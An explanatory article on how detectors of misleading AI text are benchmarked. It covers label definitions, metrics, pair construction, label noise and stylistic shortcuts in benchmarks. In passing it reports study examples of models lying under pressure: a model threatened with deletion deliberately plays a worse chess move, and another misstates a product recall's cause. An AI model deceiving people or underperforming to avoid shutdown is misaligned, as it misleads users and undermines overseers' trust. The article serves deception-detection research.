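# Measuring how well detectors catch each kind of misleading AI output, and how tuning to the benchmark distorts the result

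## What a detector of misleading text is asked to do, and how it is scored

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI writing tools, sometimes produce text that leaves a reader believing something false. A detector of misleading text is any system that reads a model's output and returns a verdict on whether it misleads, or a score for how likely that is. Researchers test detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of texts with known correct verdicts. Some benchmarks pair each misleading text with an honest twin, which is an honest text that matches it in topic, length and style.

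Suppose someone asks whether Lorvane, an invented drug, helps against migraine. The honest answer is: "In a trial of 400 patients, 60 percent of those who took Lorvane had fewer migraines after three months. So did 59 percent of those who took a placebo." The misleading answer is: "In a trial of 400 patients, 60 percent of those who took Lorvane had fewer migraines after three months. They took one tablet a day, with or without food."

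Every sentence of the second answer is true, so a detector that checks each statement against the trial report will find nothing wrong. The answer misleads by leaving out the placebo result. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, suggests that omissions are hard to catch because they leave no text to point at. To notice the gap, a detector needs either the placebo result itself or enough knowledge of drug trials to expect one. For this reason, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of misleading news previews, pairs each preview with its full context, without which there is no ground truth.

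The detector also has to judge whether a missing fact would change what the reader concludes. The honest answer leaves out the dose, and nobody would call it misleading for that. Similarly, in consumer law, the EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) treats an omission as misleading when it withholds material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision and is likely to change that decision. It also makes allowance for media with little space or time.

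### False, misleading and lying

A statement is false when it does not match the facts, whatever the speaker believes. A text misleads when it gives its reader a false belief, or is likely to. Texts are often both false and misleading, but an obvious joke can be false without misleading anyone, and the Lorvane answer misleads even though it contains no false sentences. Under the EU directive, a practice can mislead "even if the information is factually correct".

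The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is therefore not lying, but someone can lie by saying something true if they believe it is false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there. It is also possible to mislead without lying. In another example from the encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. Omissions are not lies on this definition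 because a lie requires a statement, though some writers reject that condition and count deliberate withholding as lying.

Benchmarks for AI systems use parts of this definition, and the choice of parts determines what their labels can capture. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) labels "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model itself believes to be false. It sets aside deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but true. Under its definition, a knowing falsehood can happen to be true, as in Sartre's story. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the statement be false and that the model know it. It notes that falsity is easy to check but knowledge is hard to check, because researchers have to infer it from the model's answers under neutral questioning.

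Neither label requires an intention to deceive. In a 2026 blog post on a lie-detection competition called Aletheia's Quest, the research group EleutherAI describes a model that states that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the sake of the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. A belief-based label counts this as a lie, although it would fool hardly anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, do require intention. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This includes a poker player's bluff but not a stick insect's camouflage, though both fool observers. Applying this label requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which Smith and colleagues consider difficult to justify for present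 systems.

| Label | What the labeller has to establish | Does it cover the Lorvane answer? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The facts | No: every sentence is true |
| Knowing falsehood | What the model believes | No: the model asserts nothing it believes to be false |
| Strategic deception | What the model believes and what it is trying to achieve | Only if the model left out the placebo result in order to create a false belief |
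| Misleading text | The facts, and what a reader would conclude | Yes |

A benchmark that uses either of the first two labels cannot test for omissions. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge this limit in lie detectors, which score only assertions, while a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. Using the label "misleading" avoids the question of what a machine believes, but someone has to judge what an ordinary reader would take away from the text, and careful people will sometimes disagree.

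### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a set of rules. One rule might look up every cited article in a library catalogue and flag the text if any of them does not exist. Other rules count features of wording. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) lists cues that earlier research has linked to deceptive writing by people, including fewer words, more hedging and fewer first-person pronouns. Rules like these would give the two Lorvane answers almost the same score.

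A trained classifier learns its own cues from labelled texts. A training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. The classifier can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, including patterns unrelated to whether a text misleads.

The detector can also be a language model, which researchers then call a judge. The makers prompt it to say whether the text misleads, either with a yes or no or with a number, say from 0 to 10. They may also give it the source document or name the kind of failure to look for. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) compares judges that are told the kind of failure, called category-specific, with judges that are not, called category-agnostic. Of these kinds of detector, a judge with the trial report in its prompt has the most obvious way to catch the missing placebo result.

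The last kind, the probe, uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The most familiar form, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call a linear probe, is a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on the activations at one layer and one position in the text. Activations may hold information about what the model represents as true that is missing from its output. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

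### Why failures come in categories

A detector needs different abilities to catch a fabricated source and a missing placebo result. The catalogue rule may do very well on fabricated sources, but it is useless for catching omissions. Test makers therefore sort misleading texts into failure categories, which are named ways of misleading, and score each category separately. A detector that catches 45 of 50 fabricated sources and 5 of 50 omissions has caught half of the misleading texts, and so has a detector that catches 25 of each. Readers can't tell from the overall figure which kind of misleading text will get through.

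A benchmark can divide misleading text into broad or narrow categories. Srivastav and colleagues define ten, including strategic vagueness, where a model appears to answer but hedges so much that it commits to nothing, and authority bias, where it uses an expert tone, jargon or fake citations to seem credible. They argue that a familiar label such as sycophancy is too broad to be useful, because a sentence that praises the user's perspective may be ordinary politeness in one conversation and part of a steady reinforcement of the user's beliefs in another. However, each narrow category needs enough examples to give a stable score.

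### One table, and the numbers that come from it

Suppose a benchmark holds 50 pairs in the category "fabricated source". Each misleading text cites a report that does not exist, and its honest twin cites a real one. The detector receives the 100 texts one at a time, with no indication of which ones are paired, and flags 45 of the misleading texts and 5 of the honest twins.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
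|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest twin | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are misleading, 45 / (45 + 5) = 0.90. Recall is the share of misleading texts that the detector flags, 45 / 50 = 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of honest texts that it flags, 5 / 50 = 0.10. Precision is calculated from a column of the table, and the other two are each calculated from a row. Precision therefore depends on the proportion of misleading texts in the test set, which the makers have fixed at half.

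Two further measures each compress the table into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.90 / 1.80 = 0.90

Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of honest texts that the detector does not flag, which here is (0.90 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.90.

All these 0.90s come from the symmetry of the example. A detector that flags every text has a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 1.00. Its F1 is 0.67, while its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing. F1 makes this detector look better because it ignores the honest texts that a detector correctly leaves unflagged.

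Most detectors produce a score first and a verdict second. The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a text, and its makers choose it. Say that the table above belongs to a middle threshold, and that the makers also try a higher and a lower one on the same scores:

| Threshold | Misleading texts flagged | Honest twins flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
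|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Middle | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Low | 49 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The detector is the same in all three rows. Quoting its precision of 0.97 without its recall of 0.60 is accurate but misleading.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random misleading text scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ordering. Fifty misleading and 50 honest texts make 2,500 such comparisons. If the detector gives only a yes or no, AUROC has to be computed from the counts in the first table. The misleading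 text ranks higher in 45 × 45 = 2,025 comparisons and ties in 450, so AUROC is (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90, the same as balanced accuracy. Scores carry more information than a yes or no. If they fall into the four bands marked out by the three thresholds, the misleading text ranks higher in 2,265 comparisons and ties in 180, and AUROC rises to 0.94.

Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold, whereas accuracy suffers when the threshold is poor, even if the detector ranks texts well. But anyone using a detector has to choose a threshold, and a good AUROC does not provide one. According to EleutherAI, teams in Aletheia's Quest had to submit both a score and a yes-or-no decision for every transcript. The organisers ranked the teams by balanced accuracy for three weeks and by AUROC after that.

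Paired benchmarks also allow a measure that Fox and colleagues call paired discrimination, which is easy to confuse with AUROC. It is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed text below the honest version, again with half credit for ties. With 50 pairs, there are 50 comparisons instead of the 2,500 used for AUROC, each between texts that differ in little besides the flaw. They treat it as a ceiling on what the judge can do, since in real use the judge sees a single text and has no honest version to compare it with.

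### Training, tuning and the final test

The makers of a detector can use data in three ways. Training data are the labelled texts from which a classifier or probe learns its parameters. A set of rules or a judge with a hand-written prompt may need none. Tuning data are the texts whose results the makers look at while they improve the detector. Tuning is any change they make in response, such as a new rule, a reworded prompt, a different threshold, another round of training, or the choice of one variant over another. The main suite is the set of pairs they use repeatedly for tuning. They use the final test data only once, after fixing all of these choices.

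Aletheia's Quest had separate development, validation and test sets. The organisers released the development set, on which EleutherAI trained its probes, and ran a public leaderboard on the validation set, to which teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes. They kept the test set hidden and used it to decide the final placings. Fox and colleagues set aside 151 of their pairs before their main search for better prompts and did not give them to any optimiser. They split the data by consultation rather than by pair, because pairs from one consultation share a transcript and an honest twin. If they had split those pairs between the two sets, the test set would have contained material the optimiser had already worked on.

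The table for fabricated sources shows why the main suite cannot also serve as the final test. The detector's makers look at the five misleading texts it missed and see that all five cite the same invented journal. They add a rule that flags this journal, and on the next run the detector catches all 50 texts, raising recall from 0.90 to 1.00. The rule does not affect texts that cite other invented journals, and the detector may still miss one in ten of those. The 1.00 is correct for the 50 texts in the suite, but it cannot be used to estimate recall on new ones, because the makers chose the rule for its effect on these 50.

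Subtler tuning can have the same effect. Makers who never read the texts, but try several prompts and keep the one with the best score, also favour whichever prompt happens to suit the texts in the suite. Makers who see a disappointing result on a final test, change the detector and run the test again have also tuned on that test, and they need fresh texts for the next final test.

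## Writing the pairs and deciding their labels

The two main ways to get misleading texts are to alter honest ones so that they mislead and to put a language model in a situation where it is likely to mislead. Benchmark makers know the label of an altered text because they made the change. They have to work out which of the model's answers mislead, so those labels are less certain, but the texts are more realistic.

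### Making a pair

The two answers about Lorvane form a pair. Makers who wanted such a pair would go through five steps:

1. Choose the matter and the failure category. The makers need a matter on which they know the facts and hold a source. Here the source is the trial report and the category is omission.
2. Write or collect the honest text.
3. Change one thing that misleads. In this pair, the placebo result goes.
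4. Keep everything else equal. Without the placebo sentence the answer would be a third shorter, and a detector could do well by counting words. The sentence about the dose fills the gap. Both sentences are ten words long.
5. Have people confirm the label and the category. At least two people who had no part in the writing read each text alongside the source, without knowing which text should mislead. Each records whether it misleads and how. If they disagree, the makers rewrite the pair or drop it.

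The category needs a separate check because an edit can accidentally introduce a second failure. Suppose the writer had filled the gap with "Patients reported no side effects", and the trial report mentions several. A detector could then flag the text by checking that sentence against the report, and the makers would wrongly credit it with detecting an omission.

Pairing stops a detector from scoring well by recognising the topic. If a benchmark's makers took their misleading texts from diet websites and their honest ones from medical journals, a detector could learn to flag texts about diet. In a set of pairs, every topic appears equally often under both labels, so a detector that goes by topic alone gets an AUROC of 0.5. Pairing also balances difficulty between the two labels, since an obscure trial is obscure in both texts, but it doesn't balance difficulty between categories of failure.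 If the omission pairs deal with obscure trials and the fabricated-source pairs with famous journals, lower recall on omissions may only reflect the choice of trials. Makers can reduce this problem by deriving several misleading texts, each with a different failure, from the same honest one.

The main drawback is that edited pairs are less realistic. An editor changes only one detail in a finished text. When a model produces a misleading answer itself, it writes every sentence, and it may mislead in several places at once or through the overall impression the answer gives. A detector that catches single edits may miss these cases.

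### Four kinds of edit to financial news

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, followed a similar procedure on a large scale. They collected 1,404 Yahoo Finance news items published between April and December 2025, each with a title and a summary. They used keyword rules to sort the clear cases by the kind of edit each could take, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to sort the rest. GPT-4.1 then rewrote each item using a prompt designed for that kind of edit.

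| Edit | What changes | What should stay the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Good news becomes bad, or the reverse | Companies, dates and, as far as possible, figures | Li Auto's shares fall after a downgrade → they jump after an upgrade |
| Numbers | The quantities | Events, and whether each quantity rose or fell | Alibaba plans to raise $3.2 billion → $5.1 billion |
| Sentiment | The strength of the tone | All facts and figures | Glaukos builds growth "amid market headwinds" → it shows "impressive resilience" |
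| Causation | The stated cause | The outcome | Walmart's rally comes from e-commerce → from cost management |

A program checked the length of each rewrite and had GPT-4.1 redo any that fell outside a set range. For changes of direction, the range was 0.9 to 1.15 times the original length. One finance expert then read all the rewrites and corrected or removed the faulty ones, and a second expert checked a sample. Two trained annotators then independently judged whether each item suited its category and whether the rewrite followed that category's rules. Disputed pairs went back to the experts, who removed those they could not settle.

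| Edit | Pairs before the final decisions | Pairs kept | Sample passed by the second expert | Annotators' agreement on the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 557 | 532 | 53 of 55 | 98.0% |
| Numbers | 775 | 703 | 74 of 77 | 96.4% |
| Sentiment | 315 | 253 | 38 of 47 | 84.6% |
| Causation | 395 | 338 | 55 of 59 | 95.8% |

The finished benchmark has 1,826 pairs, which is more than the number of items collected. Some items therefore seem to have supplied several pairs, although the paper also refers to 1,826 separate sources. If items do recur, anyone who splits the benchmark should keep all pairs from the same item together.

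Jiang and colleagues report 98.9 percent agreement on the category and 93.7 percent on the validity of the rewrite, and describe this as validation by domain experts. But both figures come from the two annotators, who were master's students working on pairs that an expert had already cleaned up. The annotators could also see the intended category on their screens. Blind labelling would probably have produced less agreement, because it is easier to approve a label than to choose the same one unprompted.

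The figure for category is also less informative than it looks. Nearly every item suited its category, so two annotators who approved everything without reading it would have agreed completely. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For category, the observed agreement was 98.8 percent and kappa was −0.001, so the annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict. The 98.9 percent is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when nearly all the answers are the same. There were too few bad items to show whether the annotators could spot one, so the low kappa does not show that the categories are wrong. The annotators had more to disagree about when judging whether the rewrite was valid, and kappa there was 0.72, so the lower percentage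 for validity is the better evidence.

Some faults got past all these checks. The experts rejected a rewrite in which Barclays "lowered" its price target for 3M from $164 to $170, which any reader could see was wrong without knowing the facts. But one of the pairs used to test the models changes a report that NVIDIA's shares rose into one that they fell by "more than 1,200%" over three years. A share price can't fall by more than 100%, so a detector that flags this text may be doing so only because the figure is impossible.

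Another doubt is whether the sentiment edits mislead readers. In the Glaukos pair, both versions report record sales and a higher revenue forecast, and credit the same product. The altered version is more enthusiastic, but it is not obvious that a reader would form a false belief. The annotators' rules required a stronger tone and unchanged facts, so a rewrite could pass without misleading anyone. This may explain why people disagreed most about this category.

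### Judging one paragraph, or comparing two

Jiang and colleagues give models two tasks. In the first, the model reads a single paragraph, either original or altered, and decides whether it is false. In the second, the model receives both versions, is told that one is the original and the other is misinformation, and must name the kind of edit.

They report accuracy (the share of answers that are right) and macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores computed by treating each possible label in turn as the one to catch. The detector that flags every text still has an F1 of 0.67 on misleading texts but gets 0 on honest ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.33.

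| Model | One paragraph: accuracy | One paragraph: macro-F1 | Both versions: accuracy | Both versions: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking) | 0.530 | 0.528 | 0.850 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.527 | 0.507 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.977 | 0.970 |

None of the 15 models did much better than guessing when given a single paragraph, but the best were right about 97 percent of the time when given both versions. Jiang and colleagues interpret this gap to mean that models tend to accept a plausible paragraph and detect a distortion only when they are also given the original. The newest model tested dates from December 2025, so later ones may do better.

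That may be right, but besides providing the original, the second task also reveals that one version is misinformation, so the model only has to identify the kind. A high score on that task doesn't show that the model would have flagged the altered paragraph. A fairer comparison would give the model the original and a second paragraph that might or might not be misleading, and use the same yes-or-no question as the first task.

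The wording of the first task may also have lowered the scores. The prompt asks the model to check "whether the following information is false" and to answer true or false. An answer of "true" could mean that the news is true, or that it is true that the news is false. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini scored clearly below 0.5 over thousands of texts, which is unlikely to be chance and would be consistent with misreading the question. When the prompt included eight worked examples, which make the meaning clear, GPT-5 Mini rose from 0.452 to 0.577. But the best result with examples was only 0.584, from GPT-4.1, so the wording cannot explain most of the gap.

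The published tables of model scores pool the four kinds of edit, so they do not show which kind the models missed most. The human results are broken down by kind. A finance professional and a financial engineering student each judged 80 single paragraphs, 20 for each kind of edit. The professional was right on 90 percent of the paragraphs for direction, 80 percent for sentiment, 65 percent for causation and 50 percent for numbers. The student was right on 20, 80, 80 and 50 percent, respectively. Each paragraph counts for five percentage points, so only large differences mean much.

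Jiang and colleagues conclude that people can do the task and that the models fail because of their own limitations. The professional's result supports this for changes of direction. For numbers, both readers did no better than chance, and it is hard to see how they could have, since nothing in a paragraph about Alibaba raising $5.1 billion shows that the real sum was $3.2 billion. Test makers should therefore decide what information the detector will be given before they choose their edits. Some edits are undetectable without a source, so a low score on them is weak evidence about the detector's ability.

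A model can also reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. One model rightly flagged an altered report on the carmaker NIO's results for the second quarter of 2025, but the reason it gave was that the year was 2023 and those results did not exist yet, so it would presumably have flagged the honest version too.

### Marking the words that mislead

One way to check whether a detector responds to the right thing is to label particular words and have the detector identify them. *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) does this for 280 fake news stories from an older collection, each paired with a real story. Crowd workers had written 240 of the fakes to match the real stories in topic, length and style. The other 40 were celebrity stories that had circulated on the web.

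Two annotators compared every sentence of each fake with the real story and marked the shortest stretch of words, or span, that differed from it. They then gave each span a type. "Inconsistency" means the fake changes a detail of the real story, "no mention" means it adds something the real story does not contain, and "others" covers problems such as spelling mistakes.

One real story reports that nearly 40 percent of the US institutions that answered a survey had seen a drop in applications from international students. The fake version claims that almost 70 percent of US colleges and universities had seen an increase of at least 1 percent over the past two years. The annotators marked six spans in this sentence, including the misspelled "recieved". If the whole text had a single label, a detector that reacted only to the misspelling would get full credit. When writers can change as much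 as they like, as here, the result may resemble real fake news more closely than a single edit does, but it does not fit neatly into one failure category.

Careful people sometimes disagree about where a misleading passage begins and ends. Another fake story, about a goalkeeper who returned to football after serving time for murder, claims that his "multitudes of supporters are happy to see him vindicated at last". One annotator marked almost the whole clause as a single addition. The other marked "multitudes of supporters" and "vindicated" as two separate distortions, because the real story describes angry fans and a convicted man. Liu and colleagues consider both readings defensible and settled such cases in favour of the shorter spans. After they did this in a sample of 30 stories, the annotators' F1 agreement was 0.70 for exact spans and 0.85 when any overlap counted as a match.

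Models did much worse, even though they had the real story for comparison. Without worked examples, the best of 15 models reached an F1 of 0.30 when spans had to match exactly and 0.43 when overlap counted. These scores are hard to compare with the 97 percent in the financial benchmark, where models had to name the edit rather than find it. But they suggest that having the original is not enough when a text contains several distortions at once.

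The spans mark departures from the real story, which are not quite the same as misleading words. Annotators could not use outside knowledge, so they would count a true detail as misinformation if the real story left it out. Omissions cause more trouble. An annotator comparing the two Lorvane answers under these rules would mark the harmless sentence about the dose, because it does not appear in the honest answer, but would not mark the missing placebo result.

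### When the label depends on what the model believes

When a model writes the text itself, researchers don't know the label in advance because nobody has made an edit. To label knowing falsehoods, they need a way to find out what the model believes.

Hopkins and colleagues first ask the model a question in a neutral setting and record its answer as its belief. They then ask again under pressure, for example by giving the model a role to play or threatening it with shutdown. If the second answer contradicts the first, they treat it as a possible lie. A judge model, GPT-5, then reviews it with full information about the facts, to remove borderline cases. In one chess example, a model that has been told it is a strong player finds the move that leads to checkmate. When threatened with deletion if it plays too well, it chooses a worse move and keeps that choice when asked to reconsider.

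They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in this way from eight families of models and 12 kinds of situation. GPT-5's review changed about 25 percent of the labels.

The main problem was that a model can change its answer for reasons other than pressure. A model that picks at random between two answers will contradict itself half the time when asked the same question twice, even without pressure. Hopkins and colleagues found this in their tests for sycophancy, where the user hints at an opinion and the model may adopt it. A hint sometimes shifted the answer towards the user's view and sometimes away from it, apparently by chance, but the original labelling rule counted every shift towards the user as sycophantic. Asking the neutral question several times would help, because it would show whether the model answers consistently without a hint.

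The labels were least stable for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a statement differently because the prompt presents it as the model's own. In this category, 46 percent of the labels proved unstable under review, partly because people disagree about whether such behaviour is lying, and the judges often ruled that it was not.

Changing a label does not necessarily correct it. To choose a judge, Hopkins and colleagues compared five models with one human annotator on five to ten examples in each of seven categories. GPT-5 agreed with her most often, on 53 of the 65 examples, ranging from all ten for sycophancy to six of ten for games. The seven categories did not include self-sycophancy, where the review mattered most. The judge's instructions also differ from the researchers' original definition. The researchers instructed the judge not to infer intent and to look for conflicts between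 the answer and the evidence, and they included omissions and true but misleading statements in their list of lies. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

More careful judging would still leave some doubt, because the pressure may change the belief itself. In another example, the prompt makes the model a spokesperson for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination, and the model tells a customer that the cause was a packaging defect. The model may be hiding what it believes, or it may be continuing a story in which the character says such things, without treating its words as claims about the world. A belief recorded in a neutral setting does not show which is happening.

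Texts produced in this way also don't form closely matched pairs. In one example about a public figure's criminal record, the honest answer is the single word "Yes" and the lie is two sentences long, so a detector could separate them by length. The questions that led to them are also worded differently.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Take a balanced set of 100 texts, 50 misleading and 50 honest, and suppose that 10 percent of the labels are wrong at random. Five misleading texts then carry the label "honest", and five honest ones carry the label "misleading". A perfect detector flags all 50 texts that really mislead:

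| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled misleading | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Labelled honest | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Its precision and recall are both 0.90, the same as those of the fabricated-source detector described earlier, which really did make ten mistakes. Nobody could tell the two detectors apart without checking the labels.

More generally, let e be the share of wrong labels in each half of a balanced set, r the detector's true recall and f its true false positive rate. Then:

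measured recall = (1 − e) × r + e × f

measured false positive rate = (1 − e) × f + e × r

With 10 percent of the labels wrong, a detector whose true recall is 0.90 and whose true false positive rate is 0.10 has a measured recall of 0.82 and a measured false positive rate of 0.18. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would score 0.75 on precision and recall. Random errors pull all detectors' scores towards 0.5, which makes good and mediocre detectors look more alike.

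In written pairs, the honest text is usually labeled correctly, but the edited text may be labeled misleading when it isn't, as perhaps in the Glaukos pair. If 5 of 50 edited texts are harmless, a perfect detector won't flag them, so its measured recall falls to 0.90 while its precision stays at 1.00. If these errors are more common in one category than in another, they will create a difference in recall between the two. In the financial benchmark, this could explain a low recall on sentiment edits.

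Labelling errors that follow a pattern can also raise a score. Suppose the labelling rule counts every switch to the user's opinion as a lie, including random switches. A detector that flags agreement with the user will match those labels better than one that detects real lies. Hopkins and colleagues raise this possibility about their own sycophancy labels. Adding more examples would not help, because the new labels would contain the same error.

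Many benchmark makers avoid doubtful labels by removing the texts that people disagree about. Jiang and colleagues removed 123 such pairs, 53 of them sentiment edits, and released them separately as hard cases. This gives cleaner labels but makes the benchmark easier than real use, where the borderline cases remain. Scoring the disputed texts separately at least shows how the detector handles them.

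### Choosing between written pairs and model-generated texts

Written pairs suit a detector that compares a text with a source, such as a judge that reads an answer alongside the trial report. The makers can choose how many texts to write for each failure category, and they can check the labels without any theory of what a model believes. Written pairs also suit rare failures, since the makers do not have to wait for a model to produce them.

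Benchmark makers who want to study whether models knowingly say false things need texts that the models produced themselves, because an edited news item doesn't show a writer contradicting its own beliefs. Many tests of probes also need such texts, since a model's activations may differ between producing its own lie and reading someone else's. Hopkins and colleagues had the model generate the lies partly because they suspected that earlier detectors had learned the wrong features from texts it had not written. Anyone who uses model-generated texts should allow time for labelling and have people check a sample from every category, especially those in which the judge changed the most labels.

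If the question is only whether a text misleads, a middle way is to collect real answers in which a model misled someone and write an honest twin for each, correcting the fault and changing nothing else. The 40 celebrity stories in *MisSpans* come close to this, since the fakes were already in circulation. But makers can only collect failures that somebody has noticed, so omissions are likely to be underrepresented.

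## Checking that the pairs cannot be told apart by style

If the misleading answer in an omission pair is just the other answer with a sentence deleted and nothing added in its place, a detector can do well by flagging short answers. Length is then a surface cue, a feature of wording or length that predicts the label but has no bearing on whether the text misleads.

Tuning tends to pick up such cues even if nobody is looking for them. On pairs like these, a prompt that tells a judge to distrust short answers is likely to score well, so the judge's developers keep it. In use, the judge will flag honest answers for being short and pass misleading ones that are long.

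One can check the pairs for stylistic cues by building a detector that has no means of judging whether a text misleads and seeing how well it scores. This is more reliable than reading through the pairs, because a cue may show only in averages over hundreds of texts.

### Six features and no question

TruthfulQA is a benchmark about common misconceptions, such as the idea that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. Each question in its first multiple-choice version had one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, many of them paraphrases of one another. Turner and Kurzeja (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a test-taker could often find the correct answer without seeing the question. If one option is that a song is about smoking weed and another is that it is about marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. They calculated that a test-taker who ruled out such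 options and picked the odd one out could reach 79.6 percent accuracy, although their own program reached only about two thirds.

TruthfulQA's makers then revised it. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) describe the new version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. It gives each question one correct and one incorrect answer, similar in format and length "where possible". They concluded that models had probably not exploited the old flaw, partly because nearly all models did better on the new version. That is weak evidence, since guessing alone is right half the time with two options but at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

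Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited the revised version, which has 790 questions and therefore 1,580 answers. For each answer they computed six features:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "no" or "there is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how much of it consists of hedges, such as "probably" or "often"
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
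- the number of different words divided by the total number of words

They fitted a logistic regression to these six numbers. Its inputs did not include the question, and they reflected the answer's words only through the features. They scored the classifier with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the pairs into five groups, trained on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until every answer had a score from a classifier that had not trained on it. Both answers to a question always stayed in the same group.

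The classifier reached an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUROC of 0.715. Namjoo and colleagues swapped the labels at random within pairs and reran the audit 10,000 times to see what chance would produce. The average AUROC across these reruns was 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so chance cannot explain the classifier's 0.715.

They then removed groups of features to see which ones the classifier depended on.

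| Features removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.715 |
| Hedging | 0.707 |
| Number of words, word length and variety of words | 0.674 |
| Both negation features | 0.592 |

Most of the stylistic difference between correct and incorrect answers is in their use of negation. Removing only the feature for an opening negation barely changes the score, because the count of negation words holds much the same information. An audit that drops one feature at a time can therefore miss an important cue. The word "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and none of the incorrect ones, so a detector could treat it as a mark of honesty without making an error on this benchmark.

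Namjoo and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Many of the questions ask about a misconception, so the right answer is often negative, such as that nothing happens to people who swallow watermelon seeds. They still argue that the form of the answers in a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much about which ones are true. This seems right, because we cannot tell from a high score whether a detector recognised the misconception or the word "no". Makers of new pairs can avoid the problem by asking some questions the other way round. The correct answer to "Does swallowed gum stay in the stomach for seven years?" starts with "No", but the correct answer to "Does swallowed gum pass through within days?" starts with "Yes".

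### When length gives the answer away

Two benchmarks of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, did worse in the same audit. On HaluEval QA, the six features reached an AUROC of 0.973, which fell to 0.544 without the features for length and regularity. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. On MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical research with hallucinated answers written by a model, the AUROC was 0.821. Word count alone gave 0.710, so matching the lengths would not have been enough.

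Faults like these spread when benchmarks reuse each other's examples. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and Namjoo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.971 on that part. This casts doubt on a result in another audit, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which tested 22 hallucination detectors on six benchmarks and compared them with a control that measures only the similarity of texts. The control did no better than chance on HaluBench, so *PARALLAX* treated the benchmark as free of artifacts and took the AUROC of about 0.91 that two probes achieved on it as genuine detection. If the 500 HaluBench examples it used contain the same share of HaluEval answers, length could account for much of that score. Running a length-only classifier on those examples would show whether it does.

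Longer answers can contain more hallucinations even when the benchmark's construction didn't create that link, because when models write freely, a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that for one model the share of answers with hallucinations rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI answers about chest X-rays, a predictor that used only length achieved an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence and details of the query raised it only to 0.858. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found that simple measures of length often match or beat more elaborate detectors.

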